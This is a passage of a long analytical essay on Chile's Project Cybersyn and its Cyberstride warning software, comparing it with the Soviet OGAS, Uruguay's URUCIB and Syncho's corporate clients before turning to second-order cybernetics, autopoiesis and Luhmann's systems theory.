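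Cybersyn used a telex network because computers were scarce. Ideally, every factory would have had its own computer. But Chile had only 57 in 1971, and a mainframe cost $1 million to $2 million, according to *Frictions* (Gómez-Venegas, 2023). The state computer company, ECOM, owned four mainframes and could offer Cybersyn time on only one. The team began on an IBM machine, but jobs waited more than 48 hours, so they moved to a less busy Burroughs 3500.

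Telex machines were old technology but far cheaper, and Chile already had a national network for them. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from her book, that the state telecommunications company had 400 unused machines in storage. Gómez-Venegas doubts this because the company had only 265 machines in April 1973, 50 of them in stock. The post and telegraph company had another 182 in stock, so he thinks any discovery of unused machines was smaller and happened there. But the 1973 inventory doesn't show how many machines were in storage in 1971, because the telecommunications company could have handed some over in between.

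Before a factory could join, engineers had to decide what it should report. They visited the plant, charted the flow of materials from one stage of production to the next, and compared the actual level of each flow with its capacity. A stage that could process 10 tonnes a day and was processing 8 would score 0.8. This helped them find the bottlenecks. They selected about five critical variables per plant. One measure, which Beer called "social unease", was the proportion of the workforce absent that day.

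Each variable then got a code. In TEXSAIMPEXISTENPOLSTW, for example, TEX stood for the textile industry, SAIMP for the factory and EXISTENPOLST for its stock of polyester. Someone at the factory wrote the day's figures on a form, and a secretary probably typed them into the telex machine. The figures went to CORFO and then to ECOM, whose staff ran them through the mainframe. Each firm could send data only once a day, and the team struggled to get managers to do even that, although Beer's early reports described real-time control.

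By May 1973, 26.7% of nationalized industries, together earning half of the sector's revenue, belonged to the system "to some degree", in Medina's words. The figures come from Allende's own message to Congress. Since 26.7% amounted to more than 100 industries, the whole sector must have had at least about 375, over twice as many as the state controlled at the end of 1971. Adding 100 in about a year was impressive, but the government was acquiring factories faster than engineers could model them. The figures also don't show how many of these factories reported every day or acted on the information they got back.

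### How Cyberstride raised a warning

Cyberstride used a method that the statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in 1971. *Project Cybersyn* (Blopig, 2026) explains that the program kept a running estimate of where each index ought to be and flagged improbable new readings, rather than readings that crossed a fixed limit. It then tried to identify the kind of change that had begun, for which Medina lists four possibilities: a linear trend, an exponential trend, a step to a new level, and a passing anomaly.

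Suppose a textile mill's output index has been steady at 0.80, and on Monday it falls to 0.70. A clerk may have mistyped a digit, a machine may have broken down for good, or the mill may have started to run out of yarn. On Tuesday the index should return to 0.80 if the clerk made a mistake, stay at 0.70 if the machine broke down, and fall to 0.60 if the yarn shortage is reducing output steadily.

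The program could compare them using Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an explanation after a new reading is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of that reading if the explanation is true:

P(explanation | reading) ∝ P(explanation) × P(reading | explanation)

In a simplified version of the calculation, the three explanations start out equally likely, and daily readings scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 0.03. Tuesday's reading turns out to be 0.71:

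| Explanation | Expected on Tuesday | Probability before the reading | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing anomaly | 0.80 | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| Step to a new level | 0.70 | 33.3% | 98.7% |
| Steady decline | 0.60 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

Two readings are enough to identify a step change with some confidence. An alarm with a fixed limit of 0.65 would not have gone off at all, and one with a limit of 0.75 would have gone off on Monday without distinguishing a breakdown from a typing error. The statistical method for identifying step changes was good for 1971.

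The system still ran on a shared mainframe, and data had to pass through many people to reach it. Espejo writes that data and reports came with a few days' delay, which the team called "almost real time". If the delay was two or three days, the mill's manager would have learned about a broken machine days after the people working next to it.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Medina's book and the project's technical sources in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), calls Cyberstride a complete flop at detecting problems early. This seems right for sudden faults. The case for Cyberstride is stronger for slow declines, because people on the factory floor might not notice a loss of half a percent a day, and a three-day delay would do little harm. But managers had to believe in that benefit to keep sending figures, and the delays gave busy managers a reason not to bother.

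The program also did not suggest solutions to the problems it detected. Shalizi notes that managers and officials still had to scramble for one, such as finding another supplier. Ashby's law requires a regulator to have enough different responses, and Cyberstride supplied only information. An earlier warning would not by itself relieve a yarn shortage if no one in Chile had yarn to spare.

The team got the software running quickly. Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version while engineers under Isaquino Benadof at ECOM prepared a permanent one. The first printout came on 21 March 1972, four months after Beer's arrival. "The whole thing was impossible and we did it", Beer telexed a colleague.

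### Time to fix a problem

Beer's most interesting safeguard determined who would hear about a warning and when. He wanted to protect the factories' independence while letting the government step in if a problem threatened the rest of the economy.

Under Beer's design, Cyberstride's warning about the mill would at first go only to the mill's interventor. The engineers would already have set a recovery time for that index, perhaps four days, during which the interventor could deal with the problem as they saw fit. If the index had not recovered by then, an alert would go to the textile committee at CORFO, then to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting of higher officials in the operations room, and finally to CORFO's senior management. Beer called the choice of recovery times "designing freedom". If the times were too short, officials would interfere constantly, and if they were too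 long, one factory's shortage could spread to its customers.

The staff who ran the system didn't follow this procedure. Benadof told Medina that his office received figures every afternoon, processed them, and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. In Medina's later book, as Shalizi quotes it, the staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and Espejo "all at the same time". The accounts differ on whether the factory was told, but in both CORFO heard immediately, so the factory had no time to respond first.

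The safeguard was fragile because all the data had to pass through Santiago, and it depended entirely on people there agreeing not to look, or not to tell. Medina remarks that someone from the telex room might have undone it just by walking down the hall. The factories couldn't have prevented this and might not even have known. A factory with its own computer could have kept the first warning to itself, but that was far beyond Chile's budget.

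Once CORFO could see every warning, a manager's freedom depended on how much restraint its officials showed. Managers also had a motive to distort their figures. Shalizi says they could conceal problems, exaggerate distress, or make targets easier to reach. He adds that Medina doesn't mention the issue, and suggests that it would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important. Beer's model included a remedy, an audit channel called System 3* that checks operations directly. Medina describes how the team mapped the model's five numbered functions onto CORFO but doesn't mention an audit channel.

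In April 1973 Beer warned that parts of the system could become "instruments of oppression" if people adopted them without the rest. That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar, and he complained of the "false position" this put him in. Both had reason to be interested, because a system that sends the capital daily information about every factory is useful to a government whatever its goals.

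### The simulator, the room and the dials

CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was meant to let officials test policies on a simulated economy. Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, did most of the work, using DYNAMO, a simulation language from MIT. A DYNAMO model consists of stocks and the flows that change them. For example, it calculates next month's stock of steel as this month's stock plus production minus use. It does the same for every other stock, then moves on to the next month.

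When the team tested CHECO against national statistics, the results were poor. They blamed the statistics, which had been published with different delays, and concluded that they needed real-time data. But Shalizi judges that CHECO's economy-wide models would have been extremely hard to connect to the factory-level figures sent daily by telex, and he found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker consulted them. More up-to-date data also would not have shown that the model's equations were right.

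The operations room became the project's public image. It had seven swivel chairs in a circle, with large buttons in the armrests and screens on the walls. It looked like the bridge of a spaceship, and people still often assume its screens showed live data from a computer.

The data screens showed slides. *Operative communication* (Vehlken, 2022) explains that designers drew each chart on cardboard, colored it in and photographed it. Each of the three data screens had five projectors behind it, with 80 slides per projector, or 1,200 in all. The buttons let users move from an index to related slides, somewhat like following links. But a new number could appear only after someone had drawn and photographed a new chart, so the room added to the delays from the telex network and the mainframe. The simulation screen also lacked usable data.

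The prototype room was ready in late December 1972, after delays in finding a space and getting equipment from Britain. Allende visited, but the room never became operational. Shalizi considers it no more capable than a dingy conference room with an overhead projector. That is a fair assessment of the technology, but the designers had thought carefully about how to help people without technical training absorb a chart quickly.

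Espejo concedes to critics that the room displayed a lot of information but offered few ways to communicate decisions to the outside, though he defends the concept behind it. In an earlier article, which Vehlken quotes, he criticized the room more strongly, calling it a case of a "technology-dominated agenda" that came at the expense of the enterprises' autonomy.

Beer reserved one wall, which remained empty, for a meter showing the public's mood. It would add up signals from dials in a representative sample of homes. During a televised speech, people would turn their dials toward pleasure or displeasure, and politicians in the room would see the total change as they spoke. Beer called this plan Cyberfolk and hoped it would help the government respond to opposing views without repressing them. Shalizi says a handful of prototypes existed, while Vehlken says the plan stayed at the concept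 stage. Both may be right if a few working dials were built but never connected in a network.

Even if Cyberfolk had been finished, the government would have learned very little from it. A fall in the meter could mean that people disliked the policy, the speaker or the price of bread. Beer avoided asking questions over the air because he thought it led to demagoguery, but a single dial captures almost none of the variety in what people think. The dials would also have left the response entirely to the people in the room, whereas an election at least lets voters replace the government.

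### The October 1972 strike

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when a 40,000-member association of independent truckers went on strike against the creation of a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks, professional associations and some students and farm workers joined them. Chile is more than 4,000 kilometers long and depended on trucks for food and fuel, so the strike threatened the government's survival.

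Flores set up an emergency center, where members of the Cybersyn team worked alongside senior officials. They extended the telex network beyond industry, and it carried about 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to learn which roads were open, which trucks were available and where supplies were running low, and to decide where to send fuel and raw materials.

Participants valued the network highly. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. A few weeks after the strike, Herman Schwember, another team member, wrote that the team's influence and power had "exceeded our best imagination". Flores believed the network's value during the strike had led Allende to make him minister of the economy. These people knew what had happened, but they also owed their reputations to the strike, and Silva was speaking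 more than 30 years later.

Two hundred trucks can't replace a national fleet, however well anyone directs them. The network's contribution must have been getting the most urgent loads through, which could still have made a great difference in a city about to run out of fuel.

Shalizi accepts that the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but he finds no sign that the emergency center used Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. Telex was better than the telephone mainly because it produced a written record without anyone taking notes, and he thinks telegrams would have worked just as well.

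Officials at Flores's center used feedback. They changed their orders in response to reports, and later reports showed the results. Medina describes the government's use of the network in a later strike as "real-time adaptive management". But a good taxi dispatcher also uses feedback this way, and Beer's model isn't needed to explain it. The distinctive parts of his theory were the filtering of information, the recovery times and the independence of local units. Flores's center gathered as much information as possible in one place and issued instructions from there, which was sensible in an emergency but nearly the reverse of what Beer had designed.

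A political settlement, not the network, ended the strike. Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet and, according to Shalizi, temporarily appeased the conservatives.

Afterwards CORFO used the telex figures to produce a daily report, which was delivered by hand to the presidential palace. Its charts covered production, transport and points of crisis, using data a few days old. Economic statistics had previously taken about six months to collect. A delay of a few days made Cyberstride nearly useless for catching a broken machine, but it was acceptable in an overview for the president. The reports continued until September 1973 and were probably the project's most useful peacetime product.

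The strike led Flores and Beer to opposite conclusions. Flores still found Cybersyn useful, but came to think it could do little about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, hoarding or a possible coup. Beer thought cybernetics should take on much more, including distribution and consumption, and by December he had expanded the project into a plan for regulating the whole state. In February 1973 he wrote that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed".

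Flores had the better argument. In August 1973 the truckers struck again, and the government again used the telex network to find trucks, supplies and open roads. This time opponents attacked the trucks, buses and trains that kept running, and the network couldn't prevent it. By the middle of the month, 20 people had died.

### Workers and engineers

Allende had asked for worker participation, and Beer's plans for it became more ambitious over time. In 1972 Beer proposed that workers, not managers or government experts, should control Cybersyn. He also wanted them to build the models of their own factories, since he thought nobody understood a factory as well as "the man whose life is spent working in it". Each factory would get a simple operations room with blackboards instead of screens. At Beer's request, the folk singer Ángel Parra wrote a song about the project for factory workers.

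In practice, engineers built the models. They had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but Tomás Kohn, who modeled the textile industry, told Medina that engineers often condescended to workers or ignored them and dealt directly with management. Many also played down the project's politics to avoid labor disputes. The team drew up training programs for workers but had no time to carry them out, and most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed.

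Espejo, however, recalls that engineers agreed on the performance indicators "with managers and workers". This may well have happened in some plants. But Gómez-Venegas, whose archival research supports Kohn, found that the modeling relied on university-trained engineers and their technical manuals, and he questions whether the original design gave workers any part in it. If he is right, the promise of participation was partly a later addition to the project.

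There was at least one encouraging case, the electrical appliance maker MADEMSA. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, reported that the production indices motivated employees, who used them as a basis for bonuses and to promote collective output. Beca was also the director of ECOM, so he had more reason than most managers to make Cybersyn work. MADEMSA stopped all work on the system after he left.

Kohn told Beer in April 1973 that he had not seen "a single manager really motivated by the central concept" and that only a few people on the team ever explained it. Managers accepted the work as long as it gave them better tools for managing in the traditional way. According to Beer, even members of opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, except for its emphasis on workers.

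More time would have helped with the training programs, but it probably wouldn't have given workers a say in the system. An engineer decided what to measure, a manager supplied the numbers and an official in Santiago read the results, all without needing a worker's consent. The design of the operations room also left out some workers. Beer wanted large buttons instead of a keyboard, partly so that workers could use it, but also to eliminate "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist. Medina points out that the designers assumed the room's users would be men and didn't count clerical staff as workers.

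### What the coup cut short

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Medina finds his reasons unclear and wonders whether he was willing to try anything to regain control. Shalizi, citing her book, thinks he wanted to be closer to the center of the telex network. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende was dead by 2 p.m. Team members fled CORFO's headquarters with project documents. The military tried several times to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the room.

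Many admirers blame the coup for Cybersyn's failure to achieve more. In *Nostalgia del futuro* (Cuadernos de Beauchef, 2021), a University of Chile journal's issue on the project, the editorial committee wrote that the coup cut the project short and that time has since proved the approach right. The coup did end the work, and two years was very little time to connect a national economy. With a few more years, the team could have added factories, finished the permanent software and trained some workers. Better equipment could have reduced the delays and allowed live charts on the screens.

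Other problems came from the design. The engineers had modeled production as flows of materials, but by 1973 Chile's troubles were mainly inflation, shortages, hoarding, strikes and political violence. The factory indices didn't measure these, and adding more factories to the system wouldn't have changed that. Some of the disturbances came from people who were trying to bring the government down and would have adapted to whatever it did. Beer later admitted that the model "could not adequately represent changes that had come about during Allende's term".

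Shalizi thinks that if the government had survived, a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering dashboard that tracked performance figures and alerted officials to possible changes. He thinks this could have been useful, but not a substitute for markets or decentralized planning. This modest forecast fits the evidence better than the larger claims do. Blopig, for example, partly credits Cybersyn for Chile's growth of nearly 8% in the first year of nationalization, but that year was over by the time Beer arrived.

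Espejo thinks critics and admirers focus too much on the machines. In his view, Cybersyn's "huge contribution" was the viable system model, which its engineers had to learn to apply to real enterprises. The project taught him and his colleagues a great deal about the model, but it didn't test whether an organization built on it runs better. The plans called for Beer's management structure in every plant, enterprise and industry committee, but none of this happened. Most state enterprises didn't even have a System 4, the function for monitoring the outside environment and planning ahead.

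## What happened when other governments and firms tried the same tools?

A coup ended Cybersyn before anyone could see what a finished version would do. Similar projects in the Soviet Union and Uruguay had no such interruption. Soviet ministries and factories spent two decades and about 20 billion rubles on computerized management, and two Uruguayan presidents used a system Beer had helped design. European companies also tried the Chilean software, after Espejo moved to Britain and developed it further.

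### A computer network for the Soviet economy

In the early 1950s the Soviet press denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science that served American imperialism. Scientists in military computing rehabilitated it after Stalin's death, and in its 1961 program the Communist Party called it crucial to building communism. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes this reversal in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). The appeal of cybernetics is understandable, since central planning is a problem of regulation on an enormous scale.

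Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet colonel and engineer, made an early proposal in 1959. He wanted a "unified automated management system" that would link computers at large factories and government agencies, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* says Kitov also suggested using a network of underground military computer centers, which would process military information in wartime and use their spare capacity on economic problems in peacetime. Sharing made sense because the country had very few computers, but the military didn't want civilian work on its machines. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, never backed Kitov's plan.

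Economists made a similar request to the Ministry of Defense in the mid-1960s. According to Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

By then the government had its own plan. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, dates the official program to a 1963 resolution that called for a state network of computer centers. Planners studied the network from 1964 to 1966 and found that the necessary hardware wasn't available. Two agencies also competed to dominate the network: the Central Statistical Administration, which collected economic data, and Gosplan, which wrote the plans.

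The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov turned this into a much larger project called OGAS, short in Russian for "all-state automated system." It would have connected all the major units of the economy through about 200 regional computer centers, 2,500 centers for particular industries, and 22,000 others. Small factories would have shared the larger centers' machines. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* adds that production would still have followed state plans rather than market prices, but computer models would have let planners see imbalances coming. If a steel mill fell behind, planners could work out which tractor factories would run short and revise their targets before the shortage arrived. OGAS was a design for a very large regulator whose reference values the state would still have chosen.

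The CIA thought these plans were more advanced than they were. In 1964 it reported that architects were already designing the center of the information system, but Gerovitch notes in Baltic Worlds that the institute responsible for developing the idea worked in a few rooms without a computer. The institute got its first machine in 1967 and installed it in a local high school, and its first network consisted of two computers.

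### What the Politburo refused and what the ministries built

On 1 October 1970 Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, for the money. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had promised to support him, according to New East Digital Archive. Both were away that day, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan. The Politburo refused to build the full national system but let work on separate computer systems continue. A party congress approved the concept of OGAS the following year, but this didn't affect the ministries as long as nobody had the money or authority to connect their computers.

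The separate systems multiplied, and the CIA contractor counted 3,672 computerized management systems in Soviet enterprises by the end of 1985. They covered only 8.4% of industrial enterprises, but about a third of those with more than 500 employees. Most of the systems did accounting and other routine data processing. Each ministry had also created its own information system, incompatible with the others.

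Better information often didn't help a factory because, as with Cyberstride in Chile, the computers gave its manager no new ways to respond. A television factory in L'vov had one of the country's best systems, designed to calculate supply needs to the minute. But the state planned deliveries only to within three or four months, and the factory's losses of working time barely changed. At a radio factory in Barnaul, the ministry kept cutting requests for supplies even when accurate computer reports supported them.

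Managers also had reasons to keep the computers out. A sensible Soviet manager asked for more material than the factory needed and hid some of its capacity, in case supplies failed or targets rose. Computers made this riskier because a false figure for the steel in each tractor would affect other calculations, where someone might notice the inconsistency. The manager would also find it harder to blame a calculating error.

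The equipment was also bad, and the most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week. But by the mid-1980s users had stopped naming hardware and software as their main concerns, and the contractor judged that the economic and social setting had mattered more. In the early 1980s, computers that controlled physical processes spread much faster than those for enterprise management, at about 520 new systems a year compared with 180. A computer that controls a furnace doesn't show the ministry how much steel the manager has hidden, which may partly explain why process control was more popular, though controlling a furnace is also easier than managing a factory.

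Gerovitch reports in Nautilus that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s. The later figure is roughly eight documents a day per citizen, so I would not put much weight on the exact increase. His other example, that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron, is easier to believe. Lower officials also distorted their reports to look better, and the computers passed the distortions on.

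### Gerovitch and Peters on why it failed

Gerovitch thinks this happened because the reformers depended on the people they hoped to reform. In a 2008 article quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*, he wrote that they wanted to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Officials who felt threatened could stall the idea with repeated reviews instead of rejecting it openly, and when they did introduce computers, they could use them to protect the existing hierarchy.

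Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on competition among self-interested institutions. In his account, each country behaved as the other's economic ideology would predict. ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet, had state subsidies and cooperative researchers, while Soviet agencies fought one another for money and control.

The two historians agree on much of the story, and Peters drew on a draft of Gerovitch's article. But their explanations differ on what could have saved OGAS. If rivalry was the main obstacle, a leader strong enough to make the ministries cooperate might have got the network built. On Gerovitch's account, the same leader would probably have used the network to reinforce central control, and the economy would still not have regulated itself.

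Peters better explains why there was no network. The Ministry of Defense's reply to the economists and the contest between Gosplan and the statisticians are both almost perfect examples of what he describes. Gerovitch better explains what happened to the computers that the ministries did install. A ministry could give its own factories more freedom without a rival agency's agreement, yet the CIA contractor found that the new systems mostly automated existing practices and left management much as it was.

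The comparison with ARPANET is also limited, as Gerovitch points out in Baltic Worlds. ARPANET's first goal was to let research groups share computers. It didn't require any government department to give up control of an industry, so its success doesn't show that cooperative Americans could have built something like OGAS.

### Uruguay's presidential system

Beer got another chance in Uruguay. Víctor Ganón, an Uruguayan engineer, had read about the Chilean project while studying in London in 1975. Ten years later, after the end of military rule, the new president, Julio María Sanguinetti, asked him to find a way to modernize an office that had no computers. Ganón found Beer's address in *Who's Who* and wrote to him. In *Cuadernos de Beauchef*, Ganón recalls Beer answering that he had been waiting 12 years for such a letter.

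They called the project URUCIB, for Uruguay and cybernetics. Like Cybersyn, it had a communications network, forecasting software, a place for Beer's VSM and a room for decision-makers. The software, Ciberfiltro, used the same statistical method as the Chilean program, but the data no longer had to wait for a shared mainframe. It traveled electronically to a dedicated personal computer, which automatically sent warnings to a computer in the management center. Ganón says the president could know what had happened the day before, whereas the full cycle in Chile could take more than two weeks, much longer than the few days Espejo remembers.

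At a meeting in July 1986, Sanguinetti told the team what he wanted to see. The central bank already sent him a monthly folder, mostly about money and finance, but his favorite page was near the end. It included figures for milk delivered to the national dairy cooperative, cattle slaughtered, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, cement used and building permits collected. He had advisers to study the financial figures, but as a politician he wanted to know how people were feeling, and he thought these numbers gave him some idea. They were a rough substitute for the public-mood dials Beer had proposed in Chile, with the advantage that somebody was already collecting them.

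Beer liked the president's answer, but he and Ganón disagreed about where the indicators should come from. Beer wanted to take them all from charts of how materials flowed through each industry, because he believed these would reveal instability early. Ganón's team used such charts too, but also wanted figures from the central bank, the economy ministry and other agencies. Ganón thought Beer's rule left out the outside world, including a factory's customers. Ganón was surely right to want the wider set, because Chile's factory indices had not shown inflation and hoarding, and Uruguay's president had to deal with the whole economy.

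Beer visited four times. On the last visit, in the autumn of 1987, he asked the team to call him a consultant instead of a codirector and warned that the project would take many years at its current pace. Ganón's team finished it the following August. Sanguinetti received the system on 3 October 1988 and used it until he left office. His successor, Luis Alberto Lacalle of the opposition, used it for his whole term. The province of Buenos Aires and the presidencies of Nicaragua and Argentina also adopted it, and Ganón later learned that Nicaragua was still using it in 2005.

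By the usual standards for government software, this is a very good record. URUCIB survived a change of ruling party and worked for governments with different politics. It's harder to tell how much good it did. Ganón doesn't describe a decision that either president made differently because of it, although Espejo concluded from Ganón's 2019 book on the project that the system had influenced national decisions.

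Espejo objected that the VSM had disappeared. In a letter to Ganón in December 2019, he praised the software and the management center but called URUCIB an executive information system, a display of key figures for senior managers. He had found nothing about how the model affected the structure of Uruguay's companies and institutions. Beer's theory also required balancing the variety of the center against that of local units, so that employees and companies could handle more for themselves. Espejo argued that without that work, URUCIB could not "balance power between the government and companies".

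Ganón sees a closer relationship with Chile. He describes the two projects' basic plan and organization as practically identical, and attributes most of their differences to 15 years of technical progress. One of his four teams drew VSM models of national industries. But he had told Espejo that an emphasis on balancing variety might have made cybernetics ideological. Espejo replied that managers always have some way of dealing with complexity, often a coercive one, and that choosing one way over another already expresses a political preference.

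I think Espejo is right about what URUCIB became, but I wouldn't call it a failure for that reason. Ganón's group was created by decree to study computers as a support for government decisions. Sanguinetti had not asked for a new distribution of power, and URUCIB gave him the decision support he had requested.

Beer contributed to this outcome in one way. In Chile he had wanted warnings to reach the factories first, but in Uruguay he urged the team to make sure they reached the president's center without delay or censorship. In his account, Ganón mentions no period when a company or ministry could respond first.

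### Cyberfilter and its customers

After the coup, Espejo and others from the Chilean team kept developing the forecasting software abroad. Espejo's students at Aston University in England helped produce versions called Cyberfilter as microcomputers were coming onto the market. In the mid-1980s he founded the company Syncho, with Beer as chairman. Its customers included the plastics division of Hoechst in Germany, 3M in Europe, Hydro Aluminium in Norway and a local authority in Middlesex.

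These customers cared less about the software than about understanding their own organizations. Most were large and had information departments that could write such programs themselves. They wanted help choosing performance indicators and, above all, an explanation of how the parts of their organizations fitted together. This was reasonable, because a performance index is not much use until a company has decided which units should have one and who should act on it.

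Syncho therefore moved from selling software to applying the VSM. In 1989 Espejo published a procedure for this, the VIPLAN method. Participants first discuss what their organization is for. They then model how it divides its work into units within units, map which resources and functions belong at each level, and study how the organization adapts and holds together. Espejo says colleagues and students have used the method in hundreds of projects around the world.

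His account is good evidence of what customers asked for but weaker evidence of what the VSM did for them, since he was selling the advice and doesn't report how the companies performed afterwards. He also doesn't say whether head offices gave their divisions more authority, and a company can buy an accurate diagram of itself without changing who makes its decisions.

Companies later adopted the technology without the theory. Robert Bittlestone founded Metapraxis, a British company that, with advice from Beer, built decision rooms for large companies around the world. Other firms developed their own executive information systems, and continuously updated performance indicators became common. In Cuadernos de Beauchef, Espejo suggests that these systems appealed to executives because they gave executives more control.

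### More measurement, the same authority

Governments of very different kinds adopted the measuring tools and left out the part of the plan that would have changed who decided what:

| Case | What people adopted | What change in authority the designers wanted | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Daily figures by telex and statistical warnings | Factories would get time to solve their own problems | Officials saw the warnings immediately |
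| Soviet Union | Thousands of separate management systems | Ministries would share information and decisions | Ministries kept control of both |
| Uruguay | Forecasting software and a presidential management center | Beer's theory called for stronger local units | The president's office did not pursue it |
| Syncho's customers | Indicators and models of their own structure | Units would gain autonomy under the VSM | Espejo doesn't report the results |

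The most likely reason is that the people who approved these projects already held the authority. Better figures help a minister or president whatever his goals, and receiving them takes very little power from him. Letting a factory solve a problem without him reduces his power, and he may get the blame if the factory fails. Sometimes he may also be right to refuse. Chile's government could hardly have left each factory to find its own trucks during the 1972 strike. The record therefore shows that installing the tools did not bring about decentralization, but it doesn't show that decentralization would have worked if leaders had allowed it.

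The CIA contractor suggested testing whether Mikhail Gorbachev's later reforms were really decentralizing the Soviet economy by checking whether the center was collecting less data. Cybersyn and URUCIB would both fail this test, since each gave the capital more information than it had before. A system that researchers in Novosibirsk were still developing in 1987 might have passed, because it would keep data in local databases and restrict how much of it went up to higher levels. The contractor expected resistance from senior managers, who might fear losing control, and from the managers below them, who might suspect that the new computers would end up giving the center more control.

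## Did second-order cybernetics produce organizations that govern themselves?

Second-order cybernetics counts whoever observes or steers a system as part of it. This implies that nobody can steer a country from outside, as Beer's clients in Santiago and Montevideo wanted to do from a control room. Its ideas later reached organizations through office software and rules for running meetings, whose users included an electrical firm in Rotterdam and the online shoe retailer Zappos. Some of these methods gave people a real say in how they worked, but they did best where the group was small, the work was already orderly or the owner wanted to share power. The theory explains less of their success than its supporters tend to assume.

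### The manager inside the system

Von Foerster explained the difficulty with two imaginary machines. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that changes as it runs, so the same input can produce a different output next time. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible trivial machines with four inputs and four outputs, and an observer can identify any of them by trying each input once. If the machine also has four internal states, each of the 16 combinations of input and state can lead to any of 16 combinations of output and next state. That allows 16¹⁶ designs, or about 18 billion billion. An observer who doesn't know how many states the machine has can never be sure the tests are complete.

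People are non-trivial, so a bonus that raises a factory's output in spring may do nothing in autumn if management raised the target in between. Soviet managers hid spare capacity because they had learned how their ministries reacted to good results. To predict its factories, a ministry therefore had to account for its own past behavior. Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, quotes von Foerster's view that making our surroundings predictable can be useful, but making people predictable is dangerous.

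Mick Ashby gives an example of a regulator that has to include itself in its model. The committee that sets American interest rates usually meets every six weeks. If its next meeting were six months away, the best decision today might be different, because the committee would have to wait longer to correct a mistake. Investors also act on what they expect the committee to do, so its forecasts have to allow for the effects of its own announcements.

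This limits what an outside designer can know, but a new owner can still close a factory or change a pay scale and be roughly right about the consequences. Insiders aren't necessarily good judges of their organization either. The manager of a failing department knows it well but has a strong incentive to describe it favorably, which is why Beer wanted an audit channel.

Von Foerster also proposed an ethical rule, "act always so as to increase the number of choices". Although a regulator in W. Ross Ashby's theory succeeds by reducing the number of outcomes, the two ideas are compatible if the regulator holds a few things steady so that people have more freedom elsewhere. A reliable payroll, for example, lets employees plan their own lives. But the rule doesn't specify whose choices to increase, so a manager could use it to defend a contract with no fixed hours, which gives the employer more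 choices and the employee fewer.

### Do organizations produce themselves?

In the early 1970s two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, proposed a definition of life that seemed to need no outside designer. They argued that a living system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn keep the network going and form its boundary. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. A cell makes the proteins and membrane it needs to keep making them, whereas a car factory makes cars and has to be built by someone else.

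In 1974 they and a colleague, Ricardo Uribe, simulated a minimal case on a computer. A catalyst joins particles of raw material into links, the links join into a chain, and the chain closes into a membrane around the catalyst. Links sometimes decay and leave a gap. Raw material can pass through the membrane but new links can't, so they collect inside and eventually repair the gap.

Maturana and Varela disagreed about whether human societies were autopoietic and left the question open. But Beer argued in his preface to the 1980 English edition of their work that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic, including firms, universities, hospitals and whole countries. He described autopoiesis as a special kind of regulation in which a system holds its own organization steady. A hospital can replace all its doctors, its buildings and even its official purpose over a century and still be recognizably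 the same hospital.

Varela thought this confused autopoiesis with autonomy. In his 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, he called such descriptions of institutions category mistakes. A cell produces its own parts inside a physical boundary, but a refrigerator company doesn't produce its employees, who existed before it hired them and have lives outside it. He suggested a broader term, organizational closure, for systems whose processes depend on one another in a loop, whether or not those processes produce anything.

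Varela was right on the definition. Beer's best reply would be that a firm's real components are its roles and rules, which it does reproduce whenever it recruits and trains a new operations director. But this redefines "component" to save the claim, and almost any lasting custom would then qualify.

Even if Beer were right, autopoiesis would be a poor model for self-governance, because it describes a system that preserves its own organization whether or not that organization is worth preserving. Beer warned of pathological autopoiesis, in which a part of the management, such as a planning department, starts to exist for its own sake at the expense of the whole. The definition of autopoiesis doesn't require such a department to notice or correct its fault.

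### Law that can only prompt

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided Varela's objection by treating social systems as made of communications rather than people. In his theory, developed most fully in the 1980s, each communication leads to others of the same kind. A court ruling relies on earlier rulings, and a payment enables somebody to make another payment. Law deals with what is legal or illegal, and the economy with what someone does or doesn't pay for. Neither can perform the other's operations, so each responds to the other only in its own terms.

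Suppose a law forbids a factory to discharge a chemical, and a filter would cost €50,000. The discharge is illegal, but in the factory's accounts it is a risk of paying a fine. If inspectors catch one offender in five, a factory run only for profit will buy the filter when 0.2 × the fine exceeds €50,000, which means a fine above €250,000. If the fine is lower, the factory will keep discharging the chemical and accept the risk of being fined.

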